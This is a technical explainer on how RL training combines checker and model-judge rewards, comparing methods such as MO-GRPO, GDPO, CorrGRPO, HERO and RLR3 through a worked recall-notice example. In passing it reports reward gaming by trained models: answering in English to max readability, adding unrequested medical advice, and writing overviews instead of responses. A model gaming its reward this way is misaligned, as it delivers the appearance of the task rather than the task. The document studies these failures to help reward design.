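Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how closely the advantage follows each reward when GRPO adds several together. The correlation between reward i and the advantage is

(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ·σ_i)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the sum, and X_i is the total covariance of reward i with the other rewards. Covariance is positive when two rewards tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If the rewards are unrelated, X_i is zero and the correlation is simply σ_i/σ, so the reward with the larger spread has more influence.

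In the recall notice example, the covariance is −0.042 because the judge gives higher scores to the notices that fail a check. The advantage correlates at 0.87 with the judge's average and at −0.55 with the checkers' average. Training on this group would therefore push the model towards notices with worse checker scores, even though the checkers count for half of the reward.

The spread of scores on a pass-or-fail item depends on how many responses pass it. The standard deviation is 0.5 when half of them pass, but only 0.24 when 15 out of 16 do. So an item's influence shrinks as the model learns to pass it consistently, and an item that every response passes, such as the lot number, has no influence. A judge that scores every notice between 0.7 and 0.8 also has little influence, whatever its stated weight.

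A developer could restore the balance in this group by multiplying the checkers' average by 1.68, the ratio of the two standard deviations. But the right multiplier would differ from prompt to prompt and change as the model improves.

### Normalising each signal before adding

MO-GRPO calculates that multiplier for every group. It subtracts each reward's group mean, divides by that reward's own standard deviation, and only then adds the results:

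A_i = (r_1,i − mean(r_1)) / std(r_1) + … + (r_K,i − mean(r_K)) / std(r_K)

The checkers' averages become 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the judge's become −0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and 0.45. The sums are 0.55 for A, 0.34 for B, −0.34 for C and −0.55 for D, so A now ranks first. The advantage has a correlation of 0.23 with each grader, which is low because the graders largely disagree about this group.

The formula doesn't account for the fact that a correct refund matters more than a warm tone. It ranks A first only because of how the scores happen to be spread. If the judge mistakenly gives A's tone 0 instead of 0.5, B ranks first again, with 0.35 to A's 0.04.

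Ichihara and colleagues also prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the order of the responses. This is convenient when one grader uses a scale from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1. It also means normalising each grader separately completely cancels the unbiased correction for error rates.

With a rubric, we can normalise either each grader's average or each item. Normalising the five items separately and adding the results gives A 0.15, B 1.26, C −1.26 and D −0.15, so B comes first by a wide margin. Tone and clarity reinforce each other because they tend to rise together in this group, while length and refund partly cancel because they fail on different notices. Giving every item equal influence therefore doesn't give both graders equal influence.

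Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a simple choice among 50 options. Three rewards shared the same underlying value for each option, but random noise gave them standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. Normalising worked well here because the reward with the largest spread was also the noisiest.

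In a more realistic test, they trained three small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was a readability score. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the model before training. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Method | Accuracy (BLEURT) | Readability | Wins against the untrained model |
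|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English and scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO improved both measures slightly and had the highest win rate with all three models. Plain GRPO did real harm only with Llama, and its win rates with the other two models were 53% and 66%.

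### Weights and batches in GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same normalisation and add two steps. They multiply each normalised reward by a stated weight, and they normalise the sums again over the whole batch of prompts:

S_i = w_1·A_1,i + … + w_n·A_n,i

Â_i = (S_i − mean of S over the batch) / (standard deviation of S over the batch + ε)

Here A_k,i is the normalised value of reward k for response i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The second step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds more rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

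Standard GRPO gives every group with any variation the same overall spread, but GDPO's batch step does not. In GDPO, the summed scores have a standard deviation of 2 when two graders agree perfectly, but only 0.46 in the recall notice example. The batch step divides both groups by the same number, which preserves the ratio between them, so a group on which the graders agree perfectly has over four times as much effect as the recall notices.

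Liu and colleagues argue for GDPO mainly because GRPO hides the size of reward differences when it divides by the standard deviation. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2 (with one less than the group size as the divisor in the standard deviation). When the totals are 0 and 2, GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch step, because the better response is ahead on both rewards.

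However, Liu and colleagues are wrong about one of their examples. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. GDPO does too, contrary to their claim, because the normalised values for the two rewards, though nonzero, are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights.

GDPO nevertheless did better in their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. The gains for a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for formatting.

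On maths problems, they rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on AIME, a hard competition test.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

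Both methods made the responses much shorter, but GRPO lost more accuracy. The accuracy differences were smaller on easier tests, and GRPO was slightly ahead on several of them.

Normalising also didn't make the stated weights reliable. Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7B model exceeded the limit, under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint. Liu and colleagues say this is because keeping a response short is easier than solving the problem, and the model learns the easier task first. The same could happen with a word limit and a calm tone. But these experiments used only rewards computed by programs, so they don't show how well GDPO works when a model judge makes errors.

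### How disagreement enters the denominator

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the summed reward, and Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that this depends on how the rewards vary together. For two rewards, the variance of the sum is

σ_1² + σ_2² + 2·(covariance of the two)

For the recall notices, this comes to 0.028 + 0.078 − 0.083, or about 0.023, and its square root is 0.15. If the graders' scores were unrelated, the last term would be zero and the square root would be 0.33. The graders' disagreement therefore more than doubles every advantage in the group.

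Hu and colleagues consider it useful for the size of the update to adapt to the relationship between rewards. Their objection is that rewards with large scales dominate the calculation. In their illustration, two closely related rewards and a third, mostly unrelated one go into the sum, and the third supplies 91% of the variance simply because its numbers are larger. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the correlation coefficient, which always lies between −1 and 1, and leaves the numerator alone:

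A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (√(sum of all pairwise correlations) + ε)

R is the summed reward. The pairwise correlations include each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1 unless the reward is constant within the group. Two rewards with correlation ρ therefore give a denominator of √(2 + 2ρ). The graders' correlation is −0.89, so the denominator is 0.46. The resulting advantages are 0.09 for A, 0.45 for B, −0.45 for C and −0.09 for D.

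B still ranks first, because dividing every value in a group by the same number can't change their order. CorrGRPO stops a large-scale reward from dominating the denominator, but that reward can still dominate the sum. CorrGRPO also enlarges the advantages when the graders disagree. The denominator would be 1.41 if their scores were unrelated, so the disagreement here makes the advantages three times as large as they would be in that case. GDPO instead gives such groups less influence. That seems safer when a judge's mistake causes the disagreement, but it would slow learning when the model faces a real trade-off.

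Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards, ranging from valid syntax to running speed. The table shows the average share of problems solved on four coding tests.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5B | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3B | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7B | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

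About half of the 7B model's gain over GRPO comes from one benchmark of 228 problems, of which CorrGRPO solved 55 and GRPO 36. Many of the rewards in this experiment also depend on one another, since a program can't pass its tests without running. The result is therefore weaker evidence for using CorrGRPO with a checker and a judge that often disagree.

### When the differences are only noise

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a signal full influence even when its differences are random. Suppose all four recall notices have equally good prose, and the judge gives them 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79. The standard deviation is 0.007, so the normalised scores are 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41. The random difference of 0.02 between B and D has become a gap of 2.83, which is larger than the gap of 2 between the notices that pass every check and those that fail one.

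Normalisation also amplifies rare mistakes by a checker. If one response in a group of 16 fails an item and the others pass, its normalised score is −3.87 and theirs is 0.26. This is a strong and useful signal if the response really failed the item, but a heavy penalty if it only crashed the checker.

One remedy is to skip dividing by a signal's spread when that spread is no larger than the judge's usual variation on repeated runs. Weng and colleagues never divide by the spread, because doing so can rescale the reward erratically when the spread is small. They subtract the group's average and multiply the result by a fixed 6, which keeps the advantages about as large as the usual division would. Multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing by about 0.17, so a group with a spread below that gets smaller advantages than in standard GRPO.

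If the rubric covers tone and clarity and there is no overall grade, Weng and colleagues' reward is the average of the judge's and checkers' scores. If all the notices passed their checks and the judge gave the four noisy scores above, the advantages would be 0, 0.03, 0 and −0.03, too small to have much effect on training. With the original scores, they are 0.13 for A, 0.63 for B, −0.63 for C and −0.13 for D. B is still first because subtracting the mean leaves the judge's larger spread unchanged. Weng and colleagues limit the imbalance by putting every component on a scale from 0 to 1, but components can still differ in how much of that scale their scores cover.

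They report that a separate test supported leaving out the division. Results elsewhere are mixed. Ichihara and colleagues found that GRPO without the division had a higher win rate than standard GRPO in four of five translation comparisons. But in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the version without the division produced correctly formatted output 0% of the time.

The difference in scale may explain that failure. The correctness reward had a range of six points and the format reward a range of one, so groups whose responses differed in correctness produced much larger updates than groups whose responses differed only in format. Dividing by the standard deviation would have made these updates the same size. Weng and colleagues' components all have the same range, which makes this failure less likely.

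### Keeping failing responses below passing ones

None of these methods guarantees that responses failing a check rank below those that pass. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) builds this guarantee into the scale of the reward. Its method, HERO, combines a maths checker with a reward model that gives each answer a continuous score.

Tao and colleagues first tested the two graders on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to verify. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones. With a lenient cutoff, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. They therefore sort responses by the checker's result and use the reward model only to rank responses with the same result.

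HERO splits each group into responses that pass the check and responses that fail it. Within each part, it finds the reward model's lowest and highest scores and calculates how far each response lies between them:

u = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest + ε)

A failing response gets a reward of −α + 2α·u, which lies between −α and α. A passing response gets 1 − β + 2β·u, which lies between 1 − β and 1 + β. The two ranges do not overlap only if α + β is less than 1. Tao and colleagues allow values up to 1 for each, but the values they found useful were from 0.05 to 0.2.

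The recall notices have three checked items, so a developer must decide what counts as passing. If a notice must pass all three, A and C pass while B and D fail. If the judge's average replaces the reward model's score and α and β are both 0.1, the rewards are 1.1 for A, 0.9 for C, 0.1 for B and −0.1 for D. Standard GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of 1.18, 0.78, −0.78 and −1.18.

A now clearly ranks first, and training pushes the model away from the wrong refund. But training also pushes the model towards C, which has no clear next steps, and away from D, which may be only one word too long. The quality of the guarantee therefore depends on the rule for passing.

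It also means that a checker's false negative can heavily penalise a correct response. If A's refund is written in words and the checker rejects it, A joins B and D in the failing part, where it has the lowest judge score. A's advantage falls to −0.82, the lowest in the group, and C, the only notice still passing, gets 1.70. HERO can rank a wrongly rejected response above other rejected ones, but not above one that passes.

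HERO also lets the model learn from groups in which every response passes or every response fails, where the checker alone would give every response the same reward. But the small range doesn't limit the reward model's influence in these groups. If all four notices pass and the judge gives them 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, their rewards run from 0.9 to 1.1, and dividing by the standard deviation produces the same inflated advantages as before.

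A second part of HERO gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k·(σ_u − σ̄)))

Here σ_u is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for the prompt, and σ̄ is its running average over prompts. Tao and colleagues set w_min to 0.5, w_max to 2 and k to 5, so a prompt with average spread gets a weight of 1.25. They assume that the policy can learn more from prompts with more spread, which is wrong if the reward model is just noisier on those prompts.

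Their formula multiplies every reward in the group by the weight w. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would then cancel w, because all the responses share it. For the weight to have any effect, the training code has to apply it after the division or skip the division. The reported gains suggest that it did have an effect. Adding the weight raised the average on problems with easily checked answers from 60.8 to 62.0, and the score on a set of 250 harder-to-check problems from 69.4 to 73.2, a difference of about ten problems.

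The table shows average scores after training Qwen3-4B on about 2,000 problems. Before training, the model scored 48.2 on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1 on the hard-to-check ones.

| Training problems | Tests | Checker alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
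| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row. It also had the highest average with a second, weaker model, beating the better of the two single graders by 2.0 to 5.6 points. Ranking the failing responses helped more than ranking the passing ones, perhaps because some rejected answers were correct or nearly so. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference.

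The table compares HERO only with each grader alone, so it doesn't show whether HERO would beat a normalised sum such as GDPO. But Tao and colleagues report that simply blending the two signals made training unstable.

### Stretching scores that bunch together

HERO rescales the model's scores, but a checker's scores can also need rescaling, for instance when careful and sloppy transcriptions get nearly the same text similarity. Yu and colleagues stretch such scores within each group, separately for each item, before combining the items.

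Stretching the scores to run from 0 to 1 would give the best response full credit even if every response had failed. RLR3 therefore uses a threshold τ to choose the range. The lower end is 0 if the group's lowest score is below τ and 0.5 otherwise. The upper end is 1 if the highest score is above τ and 0.5 otherwise. Each score s then becomes

lower end + (upper end − lower end) × (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

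If all the scores are equal, they map to the upper end of the range when they are above τ and to the lower end otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.5, similarities of 0.90, 0.92, 0.98 and 0.99 are all above the threshold, so they are rescaled to the range 0.5 to 1 and become 0.50, 0.61, 0.94 and 1.00. The gap between the first two grows from 0.02 to 0.11. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would become 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so the best of three failures wouldn't get full credit.

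The threshold protects the group as a whole, but individual responses can still cross it. Scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 lie on both sides of the threshold and become 0, 0.33 and 1, so the middle response drops from a pass to a fail. In the group of failures, the best response rises to exactly 0.5, which RLR3 counts as partly satisfying the item when it applies its gate. Normalising also exaggerates tiny differences, turning similarities of 0.990 and 0.991 into 0.5 and 1.

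With a threshold of 0.5, the remapping leaves every score in the recall notice example unchanged, because those scores already span the ranges it would map them to. It matters mainly for continuous scores such as text similarity or overlap between boxes. Yu and colleagues' main experiment compares the full RLR3 method with ordinary RLVR, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the remapping.

The last column of the table gives the order of the recall notices when each method starts from the two graders' averages.

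| Method | What it equalises | What it preserves | When it fails | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | Total spread of each group | Relative scales of the signals | One signal varies much more than the other | B, A, D, C |
| MO-GRPO and GDPO | Spread of each signal within a group | Order of responses within each signal | A signal varies only by noise | A, B, C, D |
| CorrGRPO | Influence of each signal's scale on the denominator | Order of the summed rewards | One signal dominates the sum, or the graders disagree by mistake | B, A, D, C |
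| Mean-only centring, times 6 | Average reward of each group | Size of the reward differences | Signals have very different scales | B, A, D, C |
| HERO | Range of the model's scores among passes and among fails | Passing responses above failing ones, if α + β < 1 | The checker is wrong, or tiny differences fill the range | A, C, B, D |
| RLR3's remapping | Range of each item's scores | Whether the whole group is above or below the threshold | Scores lie on both sides of the threshold, or differ only by noise | Item scores unchanged |

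## Combining the scores into one reward

Normalisation puts the graders' scores on a common scale, but the developer still has to decide whether a warm tone can make up for a wrong refund. The table shows the results of applying six combination rules to the original scores of the recall notices.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five items | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
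| Average of the two graders' averages | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Product of the two graders' averages | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Item average, gated on the three checkable items | 0.80 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| One pass-or-fail verdict per grader, averaged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One pass-or-fail verdict per grader, multiplied | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows assume a strict judge that fails a notice for any half point. Depending on the rule, notice B, which has the wrong refund, comes first, ties for first or gets no reward.

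### What each rule trades

The item average gives a point on any item the same weight, so A and B tie.

Averaging each grader's items first changes the items' relative weights, perhaps without the developer noticing. Each of the three checked items now makes up a sixth of the reward, and each of the two judged items a quarter. B loses 0.17 for its wrong refund and gains 0.25 for its better prose. If the developer added two more checks, for a phone number and a date, each check would count for only a tenth, and tone would still count for a quarter.

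Multiplying the two averages increases B's lead, because B loses only a third of its checker score while A loses half of its judge score. The product is zero if either average is zero, and it penalises a low average from either grader whether or not the failed item matters.

The gate doesn't allow this trade at all. A notice has to pass all three checks before its prose counts for anything.

In VerIF, Peng and colleagues use one all-or-nothing verdict per grader. The method allows averaging or multiplying the verdicts, but the experiments average them, so a response can earn only 0, 0.5 or 1. A, B and C all get 0.5, although B has the wrong refund and C has no clear next steps. Multiplying would match how Peng and colleagues define the task, which is to satisfy every constraint. But it would give all four recall notices a zero, so the model would learn nothing from the group.

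Averaging the verdicts also gives some constraints more influence on the reward than others. Suppose a prompt has one checkable constraint and five judged ones, and the model satisfies each judged constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others. Satisfying the checkable constraint always adds 0.5 to the reward. Satisfying a judged constraint adds 0.5 only if the other four also pass, which happens 41% of the time, so it adds about 0.20 on average.

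### Should good style make up for a wrong fact?

In a recall notice, a kinder apology shouldn't offset an arithmetic error, because a customer who reads B still expects the wrong amount of money. Training makes the problem worse, because the model improves on whichever items are easiest, and warmer wording may well be easier to learn than reliable arithmetic. The medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gained points in much the same way, by adding unrequested advice.

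But a gate can leave the model with little to learn from. If the model passes all three checks only 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 responses will contain no passing response, and every response in those groups will get zero. An average would still give a notice that passed two checks a higher reward than one that passed none.

A gate also increases the effect of checker errors in both directions. If the checker wrongly failed A's refund, A's reward would fall from 0.8 to 0, compared with a fall to 0.6 under the item average. If it wrongly passed B's refund, B's reward would rise from 0 to 1, compared with a rise from 0.8 to 1. Errors also add up across items. If three checkers each independently rejected 8% of correct values, 22% of the notices that should pass would get a zero.

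One softer option is to multiply a failing notice's reward by 0.3 instead of 0, which gives B 0.24 and D 0.21. If every notice in a group fails, they all get the same factor, and GRPO cancels it when dividing by the standard deviation, so the model learns as if there were no gate.

Another option is to give the checked items larger weights. If each checked item has a weight of 3 and each judged item a weight of 1, failing one check lowers the reward by more than perfect prose can raise it. The rewards become 0.91 for A, 0.86 for C, 0.73 for B and 0.68 for D. Every notice that passes all the checks ranks above every notice that fails one, as with a gate, but the failing notices keep their partial credit. The disadvantage is that tone now makes up only an eleventh of the reward.

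Gates probably work best for the few items whose failure makes a response unusable and whose checker is reliable. The refund and lot number qualify, provided the checker handles different ways of writing the amount. The word limit doesn't, unless the notice has to fit a printed label. Gating only the refund and lot number gives A 0.8, B 0, and C and D 0.7, so training pushes the model away from only B.

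### Block weights that change during training

Weng and colleagues use a weighted average instead of a gate. Their reward is (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α), where s_r is the rubric score, s_c is the checker score and s_g is the judge's overall grade. In online training, α falls from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, which is about the length of a run. When they use the reward to rank finished responses, α stays at 1. If a prompt has no working checkers, they leave out s_c and divide by 1 + α. The table shows each score's share of the reward.

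| Step | α | Rubric, checkers, overall grade | Rubric, overall grade (no checkers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 50% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 67%, 33% |
| 800 | 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

The checkers' combined share of the reward doesn't depend on how many there are. At the end of training, a single checker accounts for half of the reward, while each of ten checkers accounts for a twentieth. If a prompt asks for a short story beginning with the word "Once" and has no other checkable constraint, getting the first word right eventually earns as much as satisfying the entire rubric.

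If the recall notice's two judged items form the rubric block and its three checked items form the checker block, the final reward is the average of the two blocks' averages, and B scores higher. Early in training, the overall grade can prevent this. At α = 1, A overtakes B if its overall grade is more than 0.17 higher, or about two points on the judge's ten-point scale. A judge that noticed the wrong refund could easily mark B down by that much. At step 400, the gap must be more than 0.33, and by step 800 no gap is large enough. The schedule therefore removes the only component that could reflect how serious the error is, unless the rubric also has an item for the refund.

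Weng and colleagues measured how well the blocks enforce the checks. They took 100 prompts on which some responses passed more checks than others, sampled 16 responses to each, and scored every group ten times. The top-ranked response passed every check in 48.0% of the scorings without the checker block and in 69.5% with it. Some of the remaining failures may come from groups in which no response passed every check, and others from prose scores outweighing a failed check. They acknowledge that their fixed rule doesn't resolve severe disagreements between the components.

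### Essential and additional items

In RLR3, Yu and colleagues use the rubric to limit how much a high score on one item can offset a low score on another. Essential items cover core information that the question asks for, and additional items cover supporting facts or intermediate steps. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, and the base reward is the weighted sum of the item scores. RLR3 doesn't divide this sum by the total weight, but this makes no difference in GRPO because all responses to a prompt share a rubric.

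A mask then sets the reward to zero in either of two cases:

- At least one essential item scores below 0.5.
- At least two essential items score 0.5 or more but less than 1.

A response can therefore be only partly right on one essential item without triggering the mask, but not on two. Additional items never trigger the mask, so they only affect how the remaining responses rank. A second mask gives zero to responses that get stuck in repetition loops or mix languages, and responses over the length limit also get zero.

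The rewards depend heavily on which items are labeled essential. Suppose every item in the recall rubric has a weight of 1. If only the three checkable items are essential, A earns 4, C earns 3.5, and B and D get zero, as with the simple gate. If clarity is also essential, C gets zero because it has no clear next steps, and only A earns a reward. This is arguably the best result any rule gives for this group. But if tone is essential too, A has two half points among its essential items, and all four notices get zero.

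A mistaken essential item could cause every correct response to lose its reward. When a trustworthy reference answer is available, Yu and colleagues therefore instruct the model writing the rubric to check that the answer satisfies every essential item. Any item it doesn't satisfy is wrong or unnecessary.

They also train only on questions for which at least one of eight sampled responses scores zero on an essential item. In ViRL, one of their three training collections, this filter keeps 9,551 of 38,870 questions. The untrained model's average rubric score is 0.42 on the questions kept, compared with 0.82 before filtering. The mask therefore applies often in this data, and the model gets less practice on questions where the mask would rarely matter.

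### When good responses get zero

RLR3 applies the mask after remapping the scores within each group. When every response is above the threshold on an item, the remapping maps the lowest score to 0.5 and the highest to 1. The mask then counts the item as only partly satisfied for every response below 1, even though they all passed the threshold.

Suppose the task is to transcribe two lines of a product label from a photograph. Each line is an essential item with a weight of 1. The checker returns text similarity, and the threshold is 0.5.

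| Response | Raw scores | Remapped scores | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.99, 0.99 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Q | 0.99, 0.95 | 1, 0.78 | 1.78 |
| R | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.94, 0.94 | 0 |
| S | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

S gets no reward despite raw scores of 0.90, because it is the weakest response on both lines. R also gets no reward, although its raw scores add up to more than Q's. GRPO gives R and S the same advantage of about −1, so training discourages a nearly perfect transcription as strongly as the worst one in the group. If all four responses had scored 0.90 on both lines, the remapping would have raised every score to 1, and S would have received the full reward.

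In a group where every response is above the threshold, a response gets zero if it falls short of the group's best score on more than one essential item. For example, if there are three essential items and each of three responses is the best on a different one, every response falls short on two items and gets zero.

The remapping contributes to the problem, but the underlying cause is that a rule designed for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 treats a similarity of 0.99 as a partial failure. Even if the mask used the raw scores, all four transcriptions would get zero, since none of them is exactly 1. A developer could apply the mask to the raw scores, count anything from 0.95 upwards as fully satisfied, and remap the scores afterwards. In this example, only S would then get zero.

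The problem arises only with graded scores, such as text similarity or overlap between boxes. It may have been uncommon in Yu and colleagues' training data, which contains many mathematical questions, because the functions for mathematical expressions and times return only 0 or 1.

### A veto for known mistakes

A gate requires a response to contain something, such as the right refund, while a veto removes the reward if the response contains something it shouldn't. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto to train models that answer questions about images. A response to such a question may reach the right answer while describing an object that isn't there.

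Their rubrics label each item essential, important, optional or pitfall. The first three kinds earn weighted partial credit, which gives a rubric score between 0 and 1. A judge also decides whether the final answer is correct, and the reward combines the two:

R = α·(answer score) + (1 − α)·(rubric score)

Here α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A pitfall describes a likely hallucination or reasoning error, and a confirmed violation cancels the credit for both the answer and the rubric. With α at 0.5, a response with the right answer and 80% of the rubric credit would score 0.90, but a single violation would reduce that to zero. Under an ordinary weighted average, the same violation would lower the score only by the weight of one item.

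Tian and colleagues word each pitfall as something the response should avoid, so a score of 1 always means the response avoided the mistake. This wording matters more with a veto than with an average, because if a judge scored a pitfall backwards, the veto would cancel the reward of every response that avoided the mistake.

For the recall notice, a suitable pitfall would be telling customers that they may keep using the product. Few notices would include this, so the veto would rarely remove a group's learning signal. A gate that required notices to tell customers to stop using the product would be stricter, since it would also fail notices that don't mention continued use.

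In *V-Rubrics*, a model judge scores both the answer and the rubric, so the veto depends on a grader that makes mistakes. The judge checks each rubric item against the response without seeing the image, so an error in the item's wording directly affects the reward. If a rubric had two pitfalls and the judge wrongly reported each one in 5% of sound responses, about 10% of those responses would lose their credit. A veto is safer when a program can detect the pitfall, such as by searching for a banned phrase.

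Tian and colleagues' main version calculates advantages by normalising the answer score and each positive item separately within the group and then adding the weighted results, instead of first adding the item scores into one reward. When the judge can identify the sentence that supports its verdict on an item, that item affects only the tokens up to the end of that sentence. On four general and academic benchmarks, the average was 66.25 with answer rewards alone, 67.74 with the rubric added as a single score, and 68.04 with separate item scores. The final 0.30-point gain is small and combines two changes, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the veto.

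### Two graders on one item

Under all the rules so far, each item has one grader. Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, can score the same item with both a program and a judge. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores every item from 0 to 100, and RLCF takes the mean of 25 sampled scores. If the item also has a program, RLCF converts the program's result to 0 or 100 and averages it with the judge's mean.

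Averaging the program's score with the judge's helps when the program is too literal. In one published example, the prompt asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and one response is a jumble of several languages. The program passes it, but the judge gives it 0. If the program checks only whether the text is in Spanish, that item averages 50, and the item on accuracy scores 0. With equal weights, the response gets 25 out of 100, compared with 50 if the program alone had scored the first item.

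The same averaging does harm when the program is right and the judge can't verify the answer. Suppose a program correctly gives A 100 and B 0 for the refund, while the judge, unable to verify the arithmetic, gives both 50. The item scores become 75 and 25, which halves the gap between a right refund and a wrong one. If the other items keep their original scores and all weights are equal, B wins by 85 to 75. RLCF tells a model to write a program only when it is highly confident that code can verify the requirement exactly. The judge's score is also least useful in those cases.

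A model also sets the importance weights. To write a checklist, it looks at several responses of varying quality, lists the ways a response could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. In the published examples, the weights range only from 75 to 100. One checklist is for a question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects command at a fire. A focused, concise and logical response that never explained the effect would fail the items weighted 100 and 80 but pass those weighted 90, 75 and 75, so it could still earn 57% of the credit. This partial credit conflicts with the paper's definition of a checklist, under which a response is acceptable only if it meets every requirement.

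Early experiments revealed a related problem, in which models trained on the checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added an item with a weight of 100 to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material and suit the context. This item penalises such overviews but doesn't prevent them, because its score is averaged with the others.

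RLCF then turns the scores into preference pairs. The model being trained writes two responses to each prompt, and RLCF calculates a weighted average of each response's item scores. It keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest gap on any single item, labels the higher-scoring response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and trains the model with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, without sampling new responses during training.

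A large gap on one item can get a pair selected even when other items decide which response wins. Suppose both graders score the refund correctly, so A leads B by 100 points on that item, but the judge gives A's tone 45 instead of 50, and B wins by 80 to 79. The refund gap makes the pair likely to be kept, but the label trains the model to prefer the notice with the wrong refund. Because the label records only which response won, DPO treats this one-point lead like any other preference.

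## Where the two graders contradict each other

A reward formula averages a 1 and a 0 into 0.5 whether the graders disagree about one fact or measure two different things. In the recall notice example, B gets the refund wrong but has a good tone. Both scores can be right, so the developer only has to choose weights. The graders contradict each other when they score the same requirement differently, when one deducts for a failure that the other has already scored, or when no response could satisfy both. A developer can find most of these contradictions before training, because they come from the items and the grading setup.

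### Two ways to count a word

The sample word counter from Weng and colleagues skips numbers and treats a hyphenated compound as one word, so it counts seven words in "Follow our easy-to-use refund form for lot 4471". Splitting at spaces gives eight, and splitting at hyphens as well gives ten. A model judge applying the same word limit may use a different definition from the program's, or may not count the words at all.

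The two graders can therefore disagree about a notice near the limit without either miscounting. To find these cases, a developer can sort the disagreements by how far each notice is from the limit. A difference in definition matters only within a few words of 120, whereas a judge that can't count will also pass notices of 150 words. Testing both graders on a dozen sentences with agreed counts would also expose a difference in definition before training.

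The best fix is to choose one definition and state it in the prompt, because the model in training has to follow it too. If the prompts come from users and can't be changed, the checker could pass any notice that meets the limit under one of the common definitions. This lets through a few slightly long notices, but it doesn't penalize the model for breaking a convention the prompt didn't state.

### Different parts of the same notice

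A notice might open with "We will refund $55.50" and end with "Your $37.00 refund will arrive within ten days." If the extractor copies the first amount, the checker gives full credit for the refund. A judge that reads the whole notice may give 0 for clarity, because customers can't tell how much they will get. The checker scored the extracted amount correctly, but the judge is right that the notice is unclear.

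The extractor could instead return every amount that the notice presents as the refund, and the checker could require all of them to match. Two different refund amounts in one notice would also be worth logging as a warning.

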